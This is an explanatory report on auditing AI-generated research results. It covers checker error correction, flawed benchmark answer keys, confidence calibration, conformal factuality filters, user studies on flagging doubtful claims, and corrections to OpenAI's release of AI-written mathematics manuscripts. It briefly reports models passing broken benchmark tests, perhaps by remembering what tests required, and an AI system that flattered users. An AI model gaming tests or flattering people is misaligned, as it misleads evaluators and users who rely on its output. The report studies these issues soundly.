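| | Right, according to people | Wrong, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the model | 64 | 12 |
| Rejected by the model | 2 | 22 |

Of the 100 results in the subset, the model accepted 76 and people accepted 66, so the model's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points too high. The model accepted 80% of the whole batch, so the estimate for the batch is 80% − 10% = 70%. This is higher than the 66% given by the human grades alone because the model accepted a smaller share of the subset than of the whole batch, which suggests that the subset happened to have slightly weaker results than the rest.

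The 95% interval is about 63% to 77%, compared with 57% to 75% from the human grades alone. Without the model, people would have to grade about 150 results instead of 100 to get the narrower interval.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such intervals are valid without any assumption about the model. A poor model makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate. If the model in the example graded by tossing a coin, the interval would be about half as wide again as the one from human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight λ, chosen from the data, which sets how much the model's grades count:

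estimate = human average in subset + λ × (model average in batch − model average in subset)

With λ = 1 this gives 70% again, and with λ = 0 it gives the human figure of 66%. If the model is useless, the weight λ will be near zero.

The method requires people to grade a random subset of the results, and it treats their grades as correct. If they grade only results on which the model had low confidence, they measure its bias on difficult cases and then wrongly apply the correction to easy ones.

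### How often expert graders agree

People often give different grades to the same AI-written proof. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, several people independently graded answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. On a scale from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete solution), the two grades were identical in 56.2% of the pairs and within one point in 89.6%.

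The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Two people answering yes or no by coin toss would agree half the time, so 66.7% is low, and this matters for an audit of proofs because it depends on judging the logic.

Some of the disagreement came from people grading outside their field. The second person to grade a solution sometimes marked valid work wrong because they didn't know that a theorem the model cited existed and applied. The test's own graders know their questions better, so its actual scores are probably more reliable than these figures suggest.

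Agreement was higher on competition problems, for which graders often have a reference solution. In Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, 13 judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability q, independently of the other, then they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

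0.904 = (1 − q)² + q²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. The rate is probably higher for wrong proofs, because most of the disagreements arose when a judge overlooked an error. About 57% of the proofs in the collection were wrong, so if every disagreement came from one judge missing a flaw, each judge would have missed about 9% of the wrong proofs. Even that figure may be too low, because it assumes that the judges err independently. A flaw hidden in a plausible argument may well fool both judges, and their shared error would not show up as a disagreement.

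Several studies tried to limit these mistakes. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs in areas where they had published. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had two experts grade more than 40% of its solutions, and flagged any pair of grades that differed by more than one point on a seven-point scale. Dekoninck and colleagues let judges abstain when a proof was outside their expertise or too convoluted. They also gave judges a model's list of possible problems, without a verdict, and judges said this helped them find errors faster and more accurately.

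Checkers miss more errors when they are tired, so if a team reads one field after another, the last field may look more reliable than it is. Mixing the fields in random order spreads this effect evenly. Adding a few results with known errors near the end of each session would show whether the checkers' attention had dropped.

### Correcting for known checker error

An auditor who knows how often the checkers make mistakes can correct the error rate they report. The method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is the same correction that gives a laboratory's number of correct answers from the number its verifier accepted. For error rates, the formula is:

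true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the observed rate is the share of results that the checkers mark as wrong. Sensitivity is the share of wrong results that they catch (1 minus the false-accept rate), and specificity is the share of correct results that they accept (the true-accept rate).

The results marked wrong include both real errors and correct results marked wrong by mistake. If e is the true error rate, then observed rate = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e), and solving for e gives the formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same derivation for the share of right answers, where sensitivity and specificity swap roles.

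Suppose the checkers catch 80% of errors and report that 5% of the sample is wrong. The true rate then depends heavily on how often they reject results that are right:

| Specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3% |
| 98% | 3.8% |
| 95% | 0% |

When errors are rare, even a few false alarms can distort the estimate. With a specificity of 95%, false alarms could account for all three errors reported in a sample of 60. A specialist can remove them quickly by re-examining just those three results. Missed errors are harder to deal with, because they could be in any of the other 57.

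One way to measure sensitivity is to plant known errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven missed by every system were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The same test would work with human checkers, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the test doesn't provide the specificity that the formula also requires.

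The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the two rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the rates as well as in the sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. All else being equal, a checker with J = 0.2 therefore gives an interval four times as wide as one with J = 0.8. The paper also warns against using one set of rates to compare two systems. If a checker is better at spotting one system's errors than the other's, the corrected scores can rank the two systems in the wrong order.

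The correction fails when the checking model reports no defects in a batch that has some, because the formula can't turn an observed rate of zero into a true rate above zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked the work of AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one batch it reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

The Rogan–Gladen formula and prediction-powered inference can both adjust a model's grades. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the examples used to measure the checker contain a different share of right answers from the batch, whereas prediction-powered inference can then be biased. The formula does assume that the checker's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the examples and the batch. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to make that assumption when it measured a model's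 accuracy on 164 pairs of review comments and applied the result to 65,704 pairs. If people can grade a random subset of the batch itself, prediction-powered inference is safer because it doesn't need this assumption.

### Answer keys contain errors too

A benchmark's answer key is also a large batch that people have checked imperfectly. If an answer in the key is wrong, a system can lose marks for a right answer or gain them for a wrong one.

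SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks, each of which three experts had reviewed before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
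|---|---|
| Tests demand details of implementation that the task doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, which is a lower bound for the whole set. This selection also tends to miss the opposite flaw, tests so lax that wrong solutions pass. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details of the software's later release,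 so some of the score probably reflected memory.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those received a closer review. AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), with a researcher making the final judgement. A review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The best models' score had reached 80.3%, higher than the share of sound tasks by either count. By the engineers' count, a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, perhaps because the tests were too lax or because the model guessed or remembered what the tests required.

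OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% leaves out any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag. OpenAI could have estimated how many there were by checking a random sample of the 445. If it had checked 60 and found none broken, it could have been 95% confident that the filter had missed no more than about 22 tasks, or 3% of the benchmark.

Automated filters can miss many faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used models to look for faults in a biological data analysis benchmark where experts had already identified 24. The best single model pinpointed 13, and five models together pinpointed 20. In one faulty task, the reference program left out some genes before calculating a correlation, although the instructions didn't ask for this.

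Medical answer keys have similar problems. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that AI agents flagged 279 of 1,047 answers (26.6%) as likely errors in a test of medical calculations. Physicians reviewed seven of the flagged answers and agreed with the flag each time. Even if those seven were a random sample, the share of valid flags could be as low as about 65%. Because the physicians reviewed only flagged answers, their reviews can't be used to estimate how many unflagged answers are wrong.

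Even a random sample can mislead if the checkers miss errors, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath*, when the set was announced, that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI then had people review the set. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

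If the true error rate in 2024 was also 42% and the early reviewers raised no false alarms, they caught only about 12% of the faulty problems (5/42). The share they caught may be higher, because the set grew after 2024 and the later review may have counted smaller errors. But sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap between 5% and 42% unless the subsample was tiny.

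## How can doubtful claims be flagged, and do readers heed the flags?

An audit estimates how many results in a batch are wrong, but it can't identify the wrong ones that nobody sampled. Someone who opens an unread result needs to know how far to trust it and which claims to check first. A flag can help with both if it usually marks wrong claims and readers act on it. Most automatic flags start from a confidence figure, an estimate of how likely a claim is to be right.

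### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model calculates a probability for each token as it writes, so using these probabilities requires no extra computation by the model. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) scores a whole word by taking the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For a word with three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this gives (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3), or 0.71, which means an uncertainty of 29%. The measure's weakness is that it reflects how predictable the wording is. If a model could equally well write "Oslo" or "the Norwegian capital", each gets a lower probability, even though both are correct.

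A simpler option is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the confidence it reports tends to be too high.

One can also ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, compares the answers by meaning instead of wording. In its simplest version, a program groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

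semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Take the invented chemist Maria Lund, who finished her doctorate in 1977. If five of ten answers date it to 1975, three to 1977 and two to 1978, the entropy is 1.03, which is a good reason for doubt. If all ten say 1975, the entropy is 0, although the date is wrong. Like voting, this method misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

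A trained probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is right. Developers train it on answers that people have marked as right or wrong. Using a probe requires access to that internal activity, which users of most commercial systems don't have, and the probe may fail on topics unlike its training examples.

### Calibration and the risk–coverage curve

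Confidence figures are well calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are correct. To be useful for deciding what to check, the figures also need to be higher for right claims than for wrong ones. A model that gives every claim 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures are useless for this purpose.

A risk–coverage curve measures this second property. It shows the error rate among the claims a system keeps (the risk) for each share of claims it could keep (the coverage), starting with the most confident. Here are five claims about Lund, with invented confidence figures:

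| Claim | Confidence | Right? | Coverage if this is the last claim kept | Error rate among kept claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 98% | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| She joined the University of Bergen in 1978 | 90% | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| She finished her doctorate in 1975 | 75% | No | 60% | 33% |
| She grew up in Oslo | 60% | Yes | 80% | 25% |
| She won a national prize | 40% | No | 100% | 40% |

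Withholding the claim about the prize lowers the error rate from 40% to 25%. Also withholding the claim about Oslo raises it to 33%, because that claim was true. The error rate reaches zero only when the claim about the doctorate is withheld too, and the biography has then lost one of its three true claims. On a large set of claims the curve is smoother, but the same trade-off applies.

The curve depends only on the order of the claims. If a model's confidence figures are all 20 points too high but in the right order, a developer can correct them with a sample of labelled claims. This kind of correction can't fix a poor order.

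The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The five claims score 0.18, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the claim about the doctorate, the only wrong claim given high confidence.

### How well current models do

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and compared their stated confidence with their results. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better (lower) Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline, presumably a guesser who picks at random and states the true odds. Even a fairly accurate model can score worse than such a guesser. With four options per question, the guesser always states 25% confidence and scores 0.19, while a model that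 is right 75% of the time but always states 100% confidence scores 0.25.

Larger models and more reasoning generally helped in that test, but newer models were not always better calibrated. Developers therefore can't assume that a threshold chosen for one model will suit its successor. The test was small. It also covered only stated confidence, and probabilities or probes might do better.

The November 2026 results of AA-Omniscience, the factual test that penalises wrong answers, give one point on the risk–coverage curve for each model. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions, and about 24% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 64%, and about 8% of its answers were wrong. These points don't show which model has the better curve, because Claude Fable 5.1 might also reach a low error rate if it withheld its least certain answers.

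Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Afterwards, its reasoning was no less accurate, and most of its errors came with low confidence, which makes them much easier to flag. The analysis suggests that the model already had a usable internal signal and that training mainly improved how it turned that signal into a stated figure.

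### Conformal factuality

A confidence figure doesn't say where to draw the line between claims to keep and claims to withhold. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the line so that a filtered answer has a known chance of containing no errors. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect n calibration questions of the kind the system will face. Generate an answer to each, split it into claims and give every claim a confidence score.
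2. Have people label every claim as right or wrong.
3. For each answer, find the safe threshold, above which everything kept is right. This is the score of its highest-scoring wrong claim, or the lowest possible score if it has no wrong claims.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. Sort the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that doesn't score above that threshold, and join the rest into a text.

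Suppose nine calibration answers have safe thresholds of 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and α is 0.2. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth value, 0.80. In Lund's biography, this threshold keeps the claims about chemistry and Bergen and removes the other three.

The method works because the new answer also has a safe threshold, though its value is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine calibration questions, that threshold is equally likely to hold any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case a threshold of 0.80 is high enough to remove every error from the answer.

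In general, the guarantee is

P(every claim kept in a new answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration questions and the new question. If the safe thresholds are all different, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter isn't much stricter than it needs to be. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled answers, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

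Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three datasets and labels they made themselves. Their best confidence score came from generating five more answers to each question and counting how many contained the claim. On biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a wrong claim from about 25% to about 80%. On mathematics problems, removing only about 10% of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model.

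The guarantee would hold even with random confidence scores, but the filter would then have to delete far more true claims. An answer counts as correct even if the filter deletes everything in it, so a developer who advertises the guarantee should also report how much text the filter keeps.

The guarantee also does not cover new kinds of questions, so a threshold set on biographies may fail on legal questions. It holds only on average, not for each question. Suppose that 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that filtered answers are free of errors 95% of the time on the easy ones and 20% of the time on the hard ones. The average is 80%, as guaranteed, but someone with a hard question will usually get an answer that contains an error.

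"Correct" means only that the labellers found each claim acceptable, and an answer made up of correct claims can still mislead. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it needed more information to know which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. The description was accurate, but it no longer showed the reader that the name was ambiguous.

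### Chains of reasoning and later improvements

Filtering claims one at a time works for a biography but can remove steps that an argument needs. One of the mathematics problems was to calculate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 wrongly gave i⁻²⁵ as i and concluded that the sum was 3i. Suppose it had correctly given i⁻²⁵ as −i and the sum as i, but the first of these claims had received a low score. A filter that treats claims separately could delete that step and keep the conclusion. Everything left would be true, but the reader couldn't see where the sum came from.

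*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with this by drawing a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. In the example, removing the step about i⁻²⁵ also removes the sum, but the values of i⁵ and i⁴⁵ remain because neither depends on that step. The method then sets the threshold as before, but an answer now counts as correct only if each remaining claim is true and follows from what remains.

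This guarantee is stronger and more useful for proofs, but enforcing it can remove a lot of text, since most of the argument may depend on one doubtful lemma near the beginning. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true dependencies between claims, which may not be available in practice. If the dependency graph omits one, a conclusion can remain in the text after the claim supporting it is removed.

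Later in 2024, John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version that addresses both the average guarantee and the loss of true claims. Its guarantee can hold within chosen groups of questions, such as topics, instead of only on average over all questions. It can also issue a weaker guarantee for an answer that would otherwise lose too much text. Someone who asks a hard question might then see a useful answer marked "60%" instead of an almost empty one marked "90%".

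### Delete, soften or mark

A system can delete a doubtful claim, make it vaguer, or keep it and mark it as doubtful. For example, it could change "Lund finished her doctorate in 1975" to "Lund finished her doctorate in the 1970s", which is true. Conformal factuality can also use vaguer wording, because its proof requires only a series of increasingly vague versions that ends with an empty answer. But making a claim vaguer works only if the original is roughly right. If a system says Lund won a prize and she never did, changing the claim to "she received recognition for her work" only makes the error harder to check.

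Whether to delete or mark doubtful claims depends on how good the detector is and whether readers will check the marked claims. Suppose a report has 100 claims, 80 of them right, and a detector flags 15 of the 20 wrong claims along with 16 right ones. Deleting all 31 leaves 64 right claims and 5 wrong ones, so precision rises from 80% to 93%. Marking them lets a careful reader check 31 claims instead of 100 and end up with all 80 right claims and the same 5 wrong ones, but a reader who ignores the marks still has all 20 wrong claims. Deletion, like withholding unverified results, protects careless readers but deprives careful ones of right claims, 16 in this example.

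Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared these responses in an experiment with 148 employees of one company. Each participant read four AI-written biographies in which 43% of the claims were wrong. After each one, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

| Treatment of wrong claims | Participants | Statements judged correctly | Opened the Wikipedia page |
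|---|---|---|---|
| Shown like the rest | 27 | 78% | 58% |
| Marked in orange | 29 | 66% | 37% |
| Unmarked, with right claims marked in blue | 30 | 78% | 60% |
| Deleted | 33 | 86% | 59% |
| Softened | 29 | 90% | 56% |

People's judgements were significantly better when the wrong claims were deleted or softened than when they were marked in orange. No other difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that orange marks are worse than no marks, or that deleting is better than doing nothing. The drop in visits to Wikipedia could also be due to chance. Participants rated the system as more trustworthy when it deleted or softened claims, and they didn't rate those biographies as significantly less complete.

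The experiment makes deletion look more effective than it would be in real use. Do and Geyer took their labels from human annotators, so the system deleted every wrong claim and no right ones. Anyone who rejected each statement missing from the biography would have got a perfect score. With a real detector, some missing statements would be true and some of the remaining ones false, so the extra trust would be partly undeserved. But the orange marks were just as accurate, and people still judged a third of the statements wrongly, so even a perfect detector is of limited use if readers don't understand or follow its marks.

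### A number, a colour or a status

A mark can take several forms, which give readers different information. Here are three possible flags for the date of Lund's doctorate:

| Flag | What the reader learns | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| "75%" | The odds, if the figures are well calibrated | Where the doubt comes from |
| An orange background | Where to look first | How doubtful the claim is |
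| "Found by a model, not compared with university records" | What checking has been done and what is missing | The odds |

A number is the most precise flag, but it can't show which claims are wrong among those with the same score. If ten claims are marked "70%" and seven are right, the reader doesn't know which three to reject. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives this as the reason that showing confidence scores in earlier research made people's trust more accurate but not their decisions.

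Colour-coded flags are quick to read, and people seem to like them. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and said it made answers easier to check. These opinions don't show how well participants checked the answers. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying such scores increased trust on average. Trust rose among people who had first thought the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. The scores may have corrected both groups, but extreme first ratings also tend to move towards the middle on a second rating.

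Colour can also confuse people. Do and Geyer describe an earlier study of programming tools in which users wondered why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same study found it more effective to highlight code that programmers were likely to edit than code to which the model gave a low probability.

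A verification status takes longer to read than a score or colour, but it shows the reader what still needs checking. A reader who sees "Theorem checked in Lean, written proof not checked" knows to examine the written argument, and would not learn this from "90%" or a green background. A status also remains accurate when the confidence scores are poor, because it records which checks were done instead of predicting whether the claim is correct. Experiments on flags have mostly tested scores, colours and wording, so the case for a status rests more on reasoning than on evidence about readers. A status can also be combined with a number or colour. For a long report, the best design may be to use colour to guide the eye and make the status available for any claim the reader wants to use.

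### Do people act on the marks?

The best result for flagging by colour comes from experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues, who asked people to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a language model. Those with the language model took about half as long. But on one comparison, for which the model tended to give the wrong cargo space, only 47% of them chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable, so many people evidently didn't notice the error.

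The second experiment added colour for 120 new participants. The tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and for some participants it also marked the remaining measurements in green.

| Display | Correct on the hard comparison |
|---|---|
| No colour | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

The marks worked by prompting people to check. Among participants who began the hard comparison by asking for the whole answer at once, 15 of 31 with coloured marks asked a useful follow-up question, compared with at most 2 of 19 without them. On the easy comparison before it, only 5 of 24 with coloured marks did. People therefore spent the extra time mostly where it was needed, but more than 40% of those who saw the marks still chose wrongly.

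This was close to the best case for a flag. In 2023, the researchers used GPT-3, already an old model, and gave it the true measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison. The red marks therefore tended to fall on real errors, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figure.

Villavicencio and colleagues used ordinary confidence figures and got a much less encouraging result. They gave 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with AI answers. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded by token probability. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

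Accuracy was 66% without an uncertainty display and between 62% and 65% with one. Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly. But the displays changed behaviour. People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often (73% versus 67%), whether it was right or wrong. People who saw the diagram were less likely to open a link (32% versus 56%) or search the web (25% versus 34%).

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. Even if so, this was no advantage, because they didn't become faster or more accurate. The diagram is at least as likely to have made the answer look more thoroughly examined than it was. The study can't establish whether the level of detail caused these effects, because each level also had its own visual design and method of calculating uncertainty.

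The two experiments are compatible if a flag helps only when it falls on an actual error and checking can resolve the doubt. Both conditions held in the car comparison, but probably neither held for the medical questions, because the model was often overconfident when wrong and the questions were too hard for a quick search. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

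Hedged wording has somewhat better support. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested 404 people on medical questions. They agreed with the system less often and judged more accurately when its answers began with a phrase like the one in the title. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. People in a study led by Mark Steyvers generally overestimated how accurate language models were (UC Irvine, 2025). *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) found that people became better at judging which answers to trust when the wording of explanations better matched the model's internal confidence. Such wording helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

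General warnings are a poor substitute for marks on particular claims. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three banners on 2,610 people who discussed a problem with an AI system that tended to flatter them. The two more explicit banners slightly lowered people's trust in the system but did little to change how much its advice influenced them. Warnings about factual errors might work differently, but the study shows that people can report trusting a system less and still be influenced by it about as much.

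*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which word-level uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and didn't reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Many users may not want to spend the extra time. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried a literature-review tool said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. Those who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing to skip those checks.

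Nearly all of these participants were members of the public or office staff judging short texts. A mathematician reading a flagged proof has more skill and more reason to check it, so the flags might work better for mathematicians.

### What readers assume about unmarked claims

Marking some claims as doubtful can make the rest look verified. Research on warnings attached to false news headlines has found this "implied truth effect". *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* explains that a headline without a warning is ambiguous, because fact-checkers may have approved it or never looked at it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when people have been told how the labelling works.

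Readers have reason to trust unmarked claims somewhat more. In the report with 100 claims, 20% of all claims were wrong but only 5 of the 69 unmarked ones, or 7%. But readers may treat 7% as zero, or the detector may be worse than they think. If it had marked only 5 wrong claims and 5 right ones, 17% of the unmarked claims would be wrong, close to the 20% for the whole report, so readers would have little reason for extra trust. They may not notice the missed errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence from settings such as aviation that users overlook problems when an automated system fails to flag them.

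Positive marks carry a similar risk. *HoT* (2025) describes answers that highlight the facts in the question they rely on. In a test with 63 users, the highlights cut checking time by nearly a quarter but also made answers seem correct. The developers then had a second model rate how well each highlight matched its source. It gave a low rating to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right answers. Showing low-rated highlights in fainter colours might therefore help a little, but most highlights in wrong answers would still look sound.

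Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid flags. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), showing people relevant search results helped them detect a model's errors, but they then rated the model lower. In Do and Geyer's experiment, deleting doubtful claims raised trust, so a company that wants satisfied users may prefer to delete them, even if its detector isn't good enough.

One remedy for the implied truth effect is to label checked items as well as doubtful ones. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, who named the effect in 2020, found that it disappeared when some true headlines carried a "verified" tag, because readers could tell that the untagged ones had not been checked. A publisher of AI results could give every claim a status, including "not checked". The closest test with AI output is the car experiment, which compared red marks alone with red and green marks together. With about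 40 people in each group, the difference between 53% and 58% correct is too small to show whether the green marks helped.

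## How are errors corrected after results are released?

A label such as "not checked" describes a result when it is released. If someone later finds an error, the label must change, and so must the labels of any results that relied on the faulty one. This can be difficult for a release like OpenAI's in October, which included hundreds of manuscripts, many of them still unchecked.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October

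OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 of the resulting manuscripts on GitHub, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company published the results it judged significant enough. The other 3,600 or so problems may therefore include both problems the model failed to solve and ones it solved but OpenAI considered minor.

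Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" rather than polished papers. According to the repository, about 42% of the main results had been formalized in Lean. OpenAI published the rest with a warning that they might contain errors.

On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts affected by the sign error, two of which had relied on the third. Retraction Watch reports that each now carries a notice explaining the gap. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. One revision only updated an obsolete citation, but Infobae, citing The Conversation, reports some of the original flaws had invalidated the papers' conclusions.

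Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about 50% of the results were released without full verification. The repository's figure implies that 58% had no Lean proof. The repository's figure is more useful because it refers to a specific check, while "full verification" could mean several things.

Even the 42% is uncertain. Kevin Buzzard found that the Lean code omitted the main claim in about 38 of 290 cases. If the 42% includes those cases, Lean has checked only about 36% of the main results. But the repository's catalogue may also omit some formalizations. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 families on prominent problems and labelled the main result as formalized in 19 of them, though two of those labels rest on a partial inspection. Four of the 19 were missing from the repository's catalogue.

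Accounts also differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, says experts detected the error. Both could be true if the experts worked for OpenAI or alerted it. An internal audit is more likely because OpenAI's statement is more specific, but that account also reflects better on the company. If it is right, OpenAI was still auditing the manuscripts after publishing them.

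The known total is still three withdrawals and 14 revisions. Infobae's 29 November article repeats the three withdrawals but relies on October reports, so the current number could be higher. OSVerify's developers also allege mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints. Liu lists the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which the October release covers, among the subjects of those preprints.

### What a correction needs

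OpenAI handled one part of the withdrawals well. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the repository keeps a history of corrections and removals, so readers can see what changed. For a correction to reach everyone who needs it, a release should have:

- a stable identifier for each result, so that citations and correction notices refer to the same thing
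- a record of every version, so that readers can tell whether the copy they used contained the error
- a list of what each result depends on, so that a failed lemma marks everything that rests on it
- a public place for objections, so that people don't each have to find the same flaw
- someone responsible for answering objections and deciding whether to repair or withdraw a result

Judging whether an objection is serious is unusually hard for AI-generated work. An author who understands a proof can often do this quickly, but OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company has promised to withdraw manuscripts it can't fix, but it may first have to find people who can follow the arguments in many of the papers.

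Formal Conjectures, the open library of problem statements in Lean, has a public record of corrections. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that by 2 October the library contained 3,604 statements and had accepted 511 fixes for statements that didn't say what they were supposed to. One fix may cover several statements and one statement may need several fixes, so these figures don't give the share of statements that were wrong. Still, they show anyone deciding how far to trust the library that such mistakes are common and that people are correcting them.

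The same paper describes a project that found its mistakes before release. Its team translated 50 theorem statements into Lean by hand and reviewed them, then had AI models audit each file several times. The audits found mistakes in 11 translations. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed all the problems before publishing the dataset, when nobody had yet built on the faulty versions, so nothing else needed correcting. No further mistranslations have come to light.

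### Tracing what a failed lemma affects

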